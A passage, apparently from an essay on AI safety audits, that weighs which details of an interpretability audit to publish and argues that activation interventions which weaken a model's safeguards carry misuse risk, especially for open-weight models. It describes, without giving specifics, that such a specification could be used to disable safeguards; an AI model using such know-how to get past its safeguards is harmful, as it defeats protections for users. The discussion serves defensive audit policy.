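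Confidentiality is a harder problem. OpenAI would make its reporting requirements "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and a company could use that exception to justify almost any omission. A standard could instead list the items that must always be public, such as the claim, the counts, the controls and the number of runs. The exact vector, the layer and the scenarios could stay private, with only a hash of them published.

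The same separation would reduce the risk of misuse. A precise record of which internal change weakens a safeguard helps an auditor, but it also helps someone who wants to disable that safeguard. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk for both probes and patching. In the invented audit, the specification describes a way to make the model behave worse.

The danger of publishing a specification depends on who can change the model's activations. Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model can't run the intervention, so publication adds little risk unless the weights leak. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the weights could run it the same day. Skilled attackers might find a similar change themselves, but a tested specification would save them time and help people who lack the skill. When an intervention weakens a serious safeguard in an open-weight model, auditors should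 therefore give the full specification only to vetted reviewers, even though outsiders could otherwise have checked those audits most easily.
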